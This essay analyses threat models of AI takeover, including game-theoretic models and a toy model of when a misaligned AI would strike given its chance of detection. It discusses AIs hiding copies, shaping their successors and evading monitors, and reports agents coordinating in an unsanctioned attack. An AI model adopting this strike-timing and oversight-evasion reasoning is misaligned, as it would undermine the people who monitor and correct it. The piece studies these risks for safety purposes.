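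Most of these motives don't require killing anyone. To avoid being replaced or facing a rival, an AI would need to control only the large data centres, the chip factories and anyone who might switch it off. An AI that wanted land and energy could kill people by taking them, because people need both to live.

The relative importance of these motives changes as humans delegate more power to the AI. Early on, the greatest threat to the AI is that people will change their minds, but attacking them is risky. If it kills people later, when they can hardly threaten it, it probably does so because they are using something it wants, as with Consensus-1.

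### Why a stronger group might spare a weaker one

In 2023 Scott Alexander discussed a gentler possibility with Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI. In this scenario, many AIs with different and somewhat wrong goals come to run most of the economy, and they find it useful to keep something like the existing laws and markets. Humans become poor and lose their influence, but they have the same legal protections as everyone else. Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

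Alexander compared the humans in this world to Native Americans in the modern United States, who lost their wars with European settlers but still have some land and legal rights. They kept these partly because enough people came to object on ethical grounds to taking what was left. Native Americans could also have done enough damage in a last war that their remaining land wasn't worth fighting for. Other minorities also have reason to defend Native Americans' rights, because a government that removed one group's rights might remove another's next.

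Misaligned AIs may have no ethical objection to killing people. The threat of damage would protect humans for a while, but it would weaken as AIs took over the economy and perhaps the armed forces. Alexander was least sure about coalitions. Europeans sometimes wanted Native allies, as in the French and Indian War, and at other times formed alliances that excluded Native people.

Much would then depend on how many kinds of AI there were. Alexander and Kokotajlo expected perhaps three to ten companies to be able to train the largest models. If every copy of a company's model shared the same basic goals, there might be only a handful of factions, which could make treaties with one another and not need laws that protect individuals. If the AI that ran missile defence had different goals from the one that ran the factories, there would be more factions and more room for humans to bargain. Alexander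 asked whether it would be worth deliberately making AIs' values more diverse. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but that too many other things had to go right.

Guive Assadi makes a related argument about coalitions in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs owned property, they would have something to lose if the law broke down. Each might hesitate to rob humans, even if it easily could, because it could be the next victim. Assadi defends this idea at greater length in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), arguing that AIs would come to rely on the property system and so would not want to undermine it.

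An AI would have more reason for this fear if newer models were about to make it obsolete too. But AIs could agree on a rule that excluded only humans. Humans and AIs are easy to tell apart, so such a rule might not make any AI feel less safe.

### Could trade make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs could give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. They begin with a game between two players, humans and AIs, in which each can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so a company that shuts down or retrains an AI is attacking it. The payoffs in the game are invented numbers, and only their order matters.

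| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and humans face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

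A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. But courts can enforce small contracts. If an AI had the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, it might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

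Their total counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. They write that discounting later trades would in general only mean that more of them were needed, but this is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, then even an endless series is worth only

3 ÷ *d*

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. An AI that discounted its trades more steeply would prefer to attack even if the trading could go on forever. An AI that discounted the future by 10% a year would need to make about 180 such trades a year to prefer trading. That may be easy in a large economy, so discounting weakens the argument without refuting it.

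The assumption that the prize stays fixed at 5,000 is a bigger problem. An AI that had won could use what it had seized to build more factories, so its prize would keep growing too. Peace would be better for the AI only if people contributed something that it couldn't produce with fewer resources on its own.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people might remain useful to an AI even if it were better than them at every job. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and never has enough chips. A chip that is steering a repair robot can't be finding primes at the same time. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI might prefer to pay them to maintain its servers. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a busy lawyer may hire an accountant who is slower at taxes than the lawyer.

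But people do need energy. If the AI is short of electricity rather than chips, keeping a repair worker alive uses up the resource it values most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The same would apply to an AI short of land, as Consensus-1 is by 2030.

Giving AIs rights could also be dangerous. An AI too weak to win today might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become stronger and then attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI capable of threatening humanity would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They would also forbid AIs from spending their wealth on weapons, political influence or unsupervised improvements to themselves. To deter an attack, they suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency,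 which would hurt AIs much more than people.

The first reply is weak against the two-stage scenarios, because the AI wants a delay in most of them. Giving it legal rights would also be another way of delegating power to it. The proposal makes more sense if the AI still needs human workers and humans can enforce the limits on its growth. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that no legal right would protect people from an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by fighting them and gain nothing by trading with them.

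### Comparing a strike with the alternative

Even an AI with several motives to strike may have better options. Joe Carlsmith described how to compare them in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and refined the comparison in February 2025. An AI should consider its chance of success, how much it would value success, how bad failure would be and how good its best peaceful option is. It may also dislike something it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls this dislike an inhibition.

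Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to leave the country and live under a false name. Suppose her present life is worth 40 to her, the money and life on the run 70, and getting caught −50. She also dislikes stealing enough to take 20 off the value of success. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts fit together. The theft is worth

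0.5 × (70 − 20) + 0.5 × (−50) = 0

so she keeps her job. She would need a better than 90% chance of success before stealing became the better choice.

Delegating power to an AI raises its chance of seizing the rest, but it also makes peacefully keeping what it has more attractive. On the scale used earlier for Cotra's Alex, where complete control is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, an AI whose delegated power is worth 95 should strike only if its chance of winning is above 95%. But if there is a 20% chance that people will take everything back, the peaceful option is worth only 76, and the AI should strike if its chance of winning is above 76%.

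Humans' ability to take back power makes a strike less likely to succeed, but it also gives the AI a reason to attempt one. Giving up that ability would remove this motive but leave humans less protected if the AI struck for another reason.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes an AI that could win very easily and in many ways. Such an AI can ignore what would happen if it failed. If it is inhibited from lying, it can probably find a plan that requires no lies. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough reason to take over. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that this plan looks much worse if there is even a 1% chance that someone shuts the AI down and destroys the paperclip.

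The value of a successful takeover also depends on what survives the fight. Carlsmith compares winning a flourishing kingdom with winning one that the attacker had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI that needs working power stations and chip plants would likewise lose something by destroying them. In AI 2027, the AI has largely escaped this problem by 2030 because it has its own robots and factories. Extensive delegation can therefore make takeover as easy as the classic argument assumes, even for an AI that could never have won from inside a laboratory.

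In the discussion of Carlsmith's 2024 post, one participant quoted Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI could get very rich legally and buy as many paperclips as it wanted. On this view, even an easy takeover would make sense only if it got the AI more than trade would. Another commenter thought a misaligned AI would place almost no value on any peaceful future humans would accept, because its goals would barely overlap with human goals.

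People may not be safe even if the AI has a peaceful option. A third participant imagined AIs persuading politicians to legalise the heat pollution from factories that copy themselves across the ocean floor. The AIs break no laws and fight no war, but the factories eventually boil the oceans and kill almost everyone.

Humans could try to make cooperation more attractive. Alexander and Kokotajlo considered an amnesty, under which a misaligned AI that turned itself in would receive some of what it wanted, such as its own data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then study how its training had gone wrong. An AI that could easily take over would have no reason to accept, but a weaker one might, since it could otherwise expect to spend its existence working under close supervision or to lose out to later models. Kokotajlo worried more that humans might break their promise once the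 public learned that a misaligned AI was running in its own data centre.

### How long should it wait?

An AI that decides against striking today may still strike next year. Waiting gives it time to gain power, but people may catch or replace it first. The toy model below only illustrates this trade-off, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it.

Let *t* be the number of years the AI waits. As people delegate more to it, its chance of winning rises towards certainty:

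*p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*kt*)

A larger *k* means that its chance rises faster. Meanwhile, it faces a constant yearly hazard *h* of being caught or replaced, so its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The AI picks the time that maximises its chance of both lasting that long and winning:

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

At the best time, the gain from waiting a moment longer exactly equals the added risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives

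(*h* + *k*) × e^(−(*h* + *k*)*t*) = *h* × e^(−*ht*)

Dividing both sides by *h* × e^(−(*h* + *k*)*t*) leaves e^(*kt*) = 1 + *k*/*h*, so the best waiting time is

*t*\* = ln(1 + *k*/*h*) ÷ *k*

At that time the AI's chance of winning is *k* ÷ (*k* + *h*). The table gives some results. A hazard of 0.1 means people have roughly a 10% chance each year of catching or replacing the AI, and a hazard of 1 means they have about a 63% chance.

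| *k* | *h* | Years it waits | Chance of winning when it strikes | Chance of lasting that long and winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 36 | 83% | 58% |

Better detection makes the AI strike sooner, when it is weaker. Improved monitoring might therefore lead to an earlier attack, but it would cut the overall chance of a successful takeover from 58% to 15%. Slowing delegation by halving *k* gives people more time and cuts the overall chance from 58% to 43%.

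The model omits a great deal. In it, the AI gains nothing from cooperating while it waits, and a failed strike is no worse for it than being caught beforehand. An AI that valued its present position might never strike. The model's hazard is also constant, whereas Agent-5 in AI 2027 takes control of the systems that monitor it, so its risk of being caught falls each month, which would justify a longer wait. Consensus-1 faces almost no hazard, which is consistent with its waiting until 2030.

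An AI's chance of winning can also fall. In the 2026 variant, Agent-4 and Deep-2 force a crisis despite having only a 10% chance of taking over, because Elara-3 is about to surpass them. A war might also create a brief opportunity, which the AI would have to take before it had gathered as much power as it wanted. The AI also wouldn't know *k* and *h*, so it would have to guess how fast people were going to trust it and how close they were to finding it out.

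Humans may also decide to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare their position to that of a strong country tempted to attack a rising one while it can still win. If people realised that an AI was growing more powerful and had its own goals, they would have a similar reason to shut it down early. The AI would want to act before they reached that conclusion, but while it was confident of moving first, it could use extra time to prepare a more effective attack.

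### A weak AI in a hurry

The post *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes a similar trade-off, focusing on an AI still in training. If it waits, further training might change its goals, or the company might abandon it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a better model or a new chief executive. The AI would compare how fast its goals were changing with how fast its chances of success were improving, and choose a time to strike that balanced the two.

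An AI in this position might attack while it was still worse than people at many tasks. It might, for example, be brilliant at hacking but make silly mistakes typical of language models. Defences that would be useless against a superintelligence might therefore stop it, but people would still have to prevent a better-prepared attempt by a later model.

The AI could wait longer if it learned to protect its goals from training. According to the post, an early system probably could not do this. Delegation offers an easier way, because an AI that runs the company's research can influence how the company trains it and what replaces it, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. Handing over factories and weapons mainly raises the AI's chance of winning, while handing over research can also make waiting less risky for it.

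An AI that didn't mind its goals changing would be under less pressure to strike early. One commenter argued that early attacks were extremely likely on the assumptions pessimists usually make, mainly because AIs would overestimate their chances. But the commenter thought AIs were very unlikely to have fixed goals, and so didn't expect them to rebel early to protect their goals.

Commenters also disagreed about how well such an AI would time its takeover. One expected some AIs to break out too early and others to wait too long, because their training might not have made them good at this decision. Another predicted that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational overall. The first commenter accepted that such an AI might understand the world well, but doubted that this would make it equally sensible about its own values and future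 versions of itself. That doubt seems reasonable, because an AI trained on thousands of business decisions would still have little practice at deciding when to seize power.

### Could it wait for decades?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, writing for IAI, expects a superintelligence to wait much longer before it strikes. It could spend decades becoming part of power grids, banks, hospitals and communications while people came to rely on it for important decisions. It could also gradually steer government policy. By the time it moved openly, people would hardly be able to resist.

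The toy model produces such a long wait only when the AI's power grows slowly and it is unlikely to be caught or replaced. In the last row of the table, where the chance of being caught or replaced is about 1% each year, the AI waits 36 years. If its power grew as quickly as in the first row, it would wait less than eight years even at that low risk, because by then its chance of winning would be 98%.

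Yampolskiy's case depends on the AI being functionally immortal, but companies routinely retire software. Salib and Goldstein cite OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT in 2026. An AI that wanted to wait decades would first have to make itself very hard to replace, for instance by hiding copies or controlling the design of its successors. If people noticed it doing either, they might not let it wait that long.

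## How the scenarios' assumptions compare with events up to late 2026

By late 2026 no AI had seized power, so events can test only what the scenarios assume about the years before a takeover. The best evidence is about AI research, because several companies now publish figures on how much of it they have handed over to AI. Armies publish much less, and a robot economy barely exists.

### AI writes the code and people choose the direction

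In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Google DeepMind had not seen a comparable speedup by October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work.

According to a Russian article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human input. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) handled the other 11.9%, up from 7.5% in April, and a person checked every change before release. People also chose the research directions and worked out what had gone wrong in training. An internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with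 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two figures are a poor basis for a forecast. The agents would handle half of all code changes by about the end of 2027 if their share kept growing by the same ratio every five months, but not until spring 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points.

Google's leaders describe AI's role in building new models differently. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in November that AI models were helping to build their successors and that this was behind Gemini's recent leap (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the industry was still "pretty far from the end state" of this process, known as recursive self-improvement. Both could be right, since AI can save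 researchers a lot of time long before it can replace them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but much worse at launching them (35%).

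OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers depend heavily on the agents, even though the agents fail at more than half of these tasks. They could presumably still do the work without them, only more slowly, so they have not reached the point in Christiano's story where people can no longer cope.

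Human checking already limits what companies gain from AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but reviewing the code took longer and more of it needed revision, so firms did not get a matching increase in finished software. Firms could hire more reviewers, but letting AI review the code is probably cheaper, and it would hand over the checking as well as the work. This is why Cotra wanted companies to publish how much of their code AI both writes and reviews.

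Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar shift at the company, from people writing all the code in 2021 to agents that can write whole files. Anthropic warns that people might be more likely to lose control if AI systems could build their successors entirely by themselves.

### How AI 2027's first year turned out

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, later graded the scenario's specific predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable ones had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

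In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual results behind the average vary widely. In the story, AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. One of the graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

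The speed-up in AI research matters most to the plot of AI 2027. It was behind schedule, mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which open-source programmers took longer to do tasks when they could use AI. The project thinks its grade may therefore be too harsh, because AI became considerably more helpful during 2025 but started from a lower level than the story assumed.

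The race has also been closer than the scenario assumed. OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months, while the project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. That gap is more like the one in the 2026 variant, in which OpenBrain's American competitors are a month behind.

Before publication, forecasters at FutureSearch studied the writers' models and expected everything to take longer. They found the scenario farfetched at the time, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions were uncomfortably close to reality. The writers moved their dates later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's, then moved them earlier again in the first months of 2026.

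These grades provide little evidence about delegation outside the laboratories, because the predictions for 2025 mostly concern software, money and computing power, and people in the story hand over the government and the armed forces only later.

### Weapons and robots

Armed forces already use AI for parts of an attack. The US military's Maven Smart System picks out possible targets in satellite and drone images for people to review. Some Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target their operator has chosen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In both cases, a person usually decides what to attack.

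In AI 2027, American commanders reluctantly take humans out of the loop after an AI frightens them about Chinese weapons. A real dispute suggests that a government may want to keep that option open even without such a scare. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from military contracts, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026.

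The dispute is weak evidence that generals will soon let AI choose targets, because the Pentagon can refuse to rule something out without intending to do it. It is better evidence about whether AI developers will be able to object. A majority of the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A government that takes this view may prefer models that their developers cannot alter or withdraw. If such a model turned out to be misaligned, its developers would have no way to stop it, even though they understood it best.

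Robot production is much further from the scenario in AI 2027, in which special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, or about 45,000 a month. That rate would have to be about 22 times as high to match the scenario. Most robots in use today are also arms fixed to a factory floor, so they cannot build another factory.

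Almost nothing that has happened so far supports the speed the scenario assumes for its robot build-up, and people have not yet given AI the robot workforce it would most need to manage without them. This does not refute the scenario, because the build-up begins only once superintelligent AI is running it.

### A warning, and some attempts to slow down

In August 2026, METR reported that many OpenAI agents had coordinated in an unsanctioned attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

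Copies of one company's AI can therefore act together against the company's wishes. Cotra's scenario depends on this, and critics of Christiano's scenario doubted that AIs with different goals would do it. Breaking into a company's servers is still very far from defeating a government, and people discovered the break-in.

OpenAI researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and the growth sped up after the attack. This was a better response than Cotra assumed, at least in quantity. It is unclear from the 77% figure whether the researchers removed the cause of the behaviour or only trained the agents not to show it. In Cotra's story, such training teaches the AI to be more patient.

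Cotra also assumed that companies would race ahead, and plenty of evidence supports this. Mathur reports that Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and that Kavukcuoglu considers being at the frontier "priority zero". Pichai told Big Technology that Google was giving up some cloud revenue to leave enough computing power for its most advanced AI.

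But in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). With competitors so close behind, the decision must have been expensive. It counts against any claim that competition always overrides safety concerns, although OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for release in November. It is less reassuring about the AI in Cotra's story, which passes every test its developers can devise.

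Some people at AI companies want governments to help them slow down. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the statement in his newsletter, and its signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of the three named companies. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, according to the Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* (2026).

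In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require a company that had built a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

In AI 2027, such a 90-day wait would have kept Agent-4 from starting work on Agent-5 until December 2027, so the committee would have had the leaked evidence before Agent-4 could design anything. But DeepCent is only two months behind, and Amodei's law would not bind it unless China agreed to a similar rule.

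In late 2026 the wait was still a proposal, but the companies' leaders had asked for limits more openly than the scenarios assumed. It is harder to tell whether the companies will accept limits that would make them lose their lead, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

More capable AI is better at both hiding misbehaviour and catching it. The race between these two abilities is hard to capture in a story. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this race, designed mainly by David Johnston.

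The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that resist oversight and correction, and those systems tend to produce more like themselves. The model classifies labour by how the AI behaves in each task, so a single AI that misbehaves 5% of the time contributes to both pools.

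Let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and let *h* be the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. New uncooperative labour comes from three sources: mistakes by cooperative AI, mistakes by humans, and uncooperative AI reproducing itself. Developers catch and fix a fraction *x* of it, which leaves

*U* = (1 − *x*) × [*k* × (1 − *q*) + *k* × *h* + *r* × *q*]

Here *k* is the leakage rate, meaning how often well-intentioned work produces uncooperative AI by accident. EleutherAI allows different rates for humans and AI but sets them equal in its central estimate. The number *r* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. If *F* is all the new labour produced, the uncooperative share changes according to

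*q*′ = *γ* × (*U* ÷ *F* − *q*)

The share moves towards the fraction of new labour that is uncooperative, at a rate set by *γ*. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar, so the speed of progress affects when the share reaches each level but not the path it follows.

The fraction that developers fix depends on three quantities. If *s* is the misbehaviour they know about and have fixed, *b* is what they know about but have not fixed, and *e* is what escapes their monitoring, then

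*x* = *s* ÷ (*b* + *s* + *e*)

Humans and cooperative AI add to *b* by finding problems, which move to *s* as developers fix them. Uncooperative AI adds to *e* by learning to evade the monitors. But *e* also grows even when nobody is hiding anything, because larger and faster AI projects are harder to check.

EleutherAI starts with an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, based on tests and monitoring by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It guesses that monitoring catches about half of all misbehaviour, so it puts the true share at 5%. It sets *k* at about 0.062 and *r* at 1. With these values, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%.

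Once human labour has become negligible, the uncooperative share of AI labour stops rising at 25%. At that point, 100 units of AI labour include 75 cooperative units, which accidentally produce about 4.7 uncooperative ones, and 25 uncooperative units, which reproduce themselves, making 29.7 in total. The central values imply that developers by then fix only about 19% of these, compared with 28% at the start, so 24 remain. Total output is about 96 units because developers throw away some of the work they catch, and 24 out of 96 is again 25%.

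The share is lower at first because humans do most of the work of building AI, and most new labour comes from them. As AI takes over that work, the uncooperative pool's ability to reproduce itself matters more. EleutherAI therefore predicts that observed misbehaviour will start to curve upwards unless companies do more to stop it.

EleutherAI calls any share above 10% high-risk but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Fairly small changes to the assumptions can move the result across it.

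| Change to the central estimate | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Leakage is about half as high | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces itself about 30% less well | Just under 10% |
| Developers do about three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems about six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself | About 1.5% |

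Slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover of the labour pool. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges it considered plausible, 35% of the runs stayed below 10%.

The most important weakness is in the last row of the table. EleutherAI counts all present misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in later systems, while acknowledging that most of it does not. It expects this to change but has no measurement of how fast. It chose *r* = 1 because it had no strong evidence for any other number. It also keeps the leakage rate constant, assumes that developers never "fix" good behaviour by mistake, and leaves out policy changes in response to bad news. EleutherAI does not trust the model once the uncooperative pool is large enough to fight back openly. The 25% is best read as an illustration of how a small problem could grow, not a forecast.

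One of its predictions does have some support. If monitoring improves, newer tests should find more misbehaviour in an unchanged older model. This is roughly what happened when Anthropic retested the same models with newer methods, so the true rate was evidently higher than the earlier tests suggested.

Observed misbehaviour is also a useful warning in the model. If it is no higher than today when AI labour catches up with human labour, the chance of staying below 10% in the long run is 60%, compared with 29% if it has risen. But every good path has a bad one that looks almost identical, so low observed misbehaviour does not prove that things are going well.

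### Is there a moment when people hand over control?

EleutherAI found no single event in its model that decides whether people keep control, and nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour. On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that point and takes more than five years to reach 20%. Many of the other failing runs are faster, but they are usually just as smooth. On this view, a company has to keep catching and correcting misbehaviour indefinitely rather than prepare for a single handover.

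AI 2027 is much more abrupt. Agent-3 does not plot against anyone, but Agent-4, which arrives a few months later, does. EleutherAI represents this by raising the leakage rate to 0.9, so almost all the AI that cooperative AI builds is uncooperative. The uncooperative share then rises sharply. Observed misbehaviour does too, because the new AI needs time to learn how to evade the monitors. Similarly, researchers in AI 2027 find evidence against Agent-4 within weeks.

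At that leakage rate, keeping the uncooperative share down to just over 10% would take about 30 times as much success at both monitoring and fixing. EleutherAI thinks this would probably require slowing AI development drastically, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

The smoothness comes partly from how EleutherAI built the model. As EleutherAI points out, the equations cannot produce a jump if the rates are constant. Real leakage might jump if a new training method produced AI with very different goals, or if developers switched to models whose reasoning people could not read.

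The model also counts AI labour without accounting for what it controls. If a quarter of AI labour is uncooperative but only writes routine code, people may be able to remove it easily. A much smaller share could be enough for a coup if it ran the company's cybersecurity, as Agent-4 does. People could therefore lose control of AI research gradually and still face a sudden seizure of power at the end.

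### Are stories with so many steps improbable?

A critic could accept that each step in AI 2027 is plausible and still doubt the whole. If there are ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The calculation is right for the exact story, and the people who write these scenarios would mostly agree. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about their Sable scenario.

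But it wrongly treats the steps as independent. A committee is more likely to keep using an AI that has passed its tests, and politicians are more likely to trust an AI that the committee has approved. Someone who estimates the probability of each step in isolation will underestimate the chance of the whole sequence.

Most of the steps in these scenarios are also unnecessary for a takeover. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 might have tried to win without a pact if the Chinese AI had refused to make one. In Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, "disjunctive" means that any one of several routes would be enough. The scenarios disagree about robots, pandemics, the number of AIs and how long the takeover takes, but most of them share a few steps. AI becomes capable enough to threaten humanity, its goals are wrong and people fail to correct them in time, and it acquires, with or without permission, the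 means to resist being stopped.

Suppose those shared steps have already happened and there are three possible routes to a takeover, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

even though each individual story will probably fail. The routes may not be independent either. If developers could reliably read an AI's thoughts, for example, they might block all three at once.

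The reply therefore answers the objection that the stories are too detailed, but it does not show that the shared steps are likely. A critic can still argue that developers will correct the AI's goals in time, and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that failed its alignment tests is some evidence for that. The overlap between the stories is also a reason for optimism, because preventing just one of the shared steps would prevent most of the takeovers.
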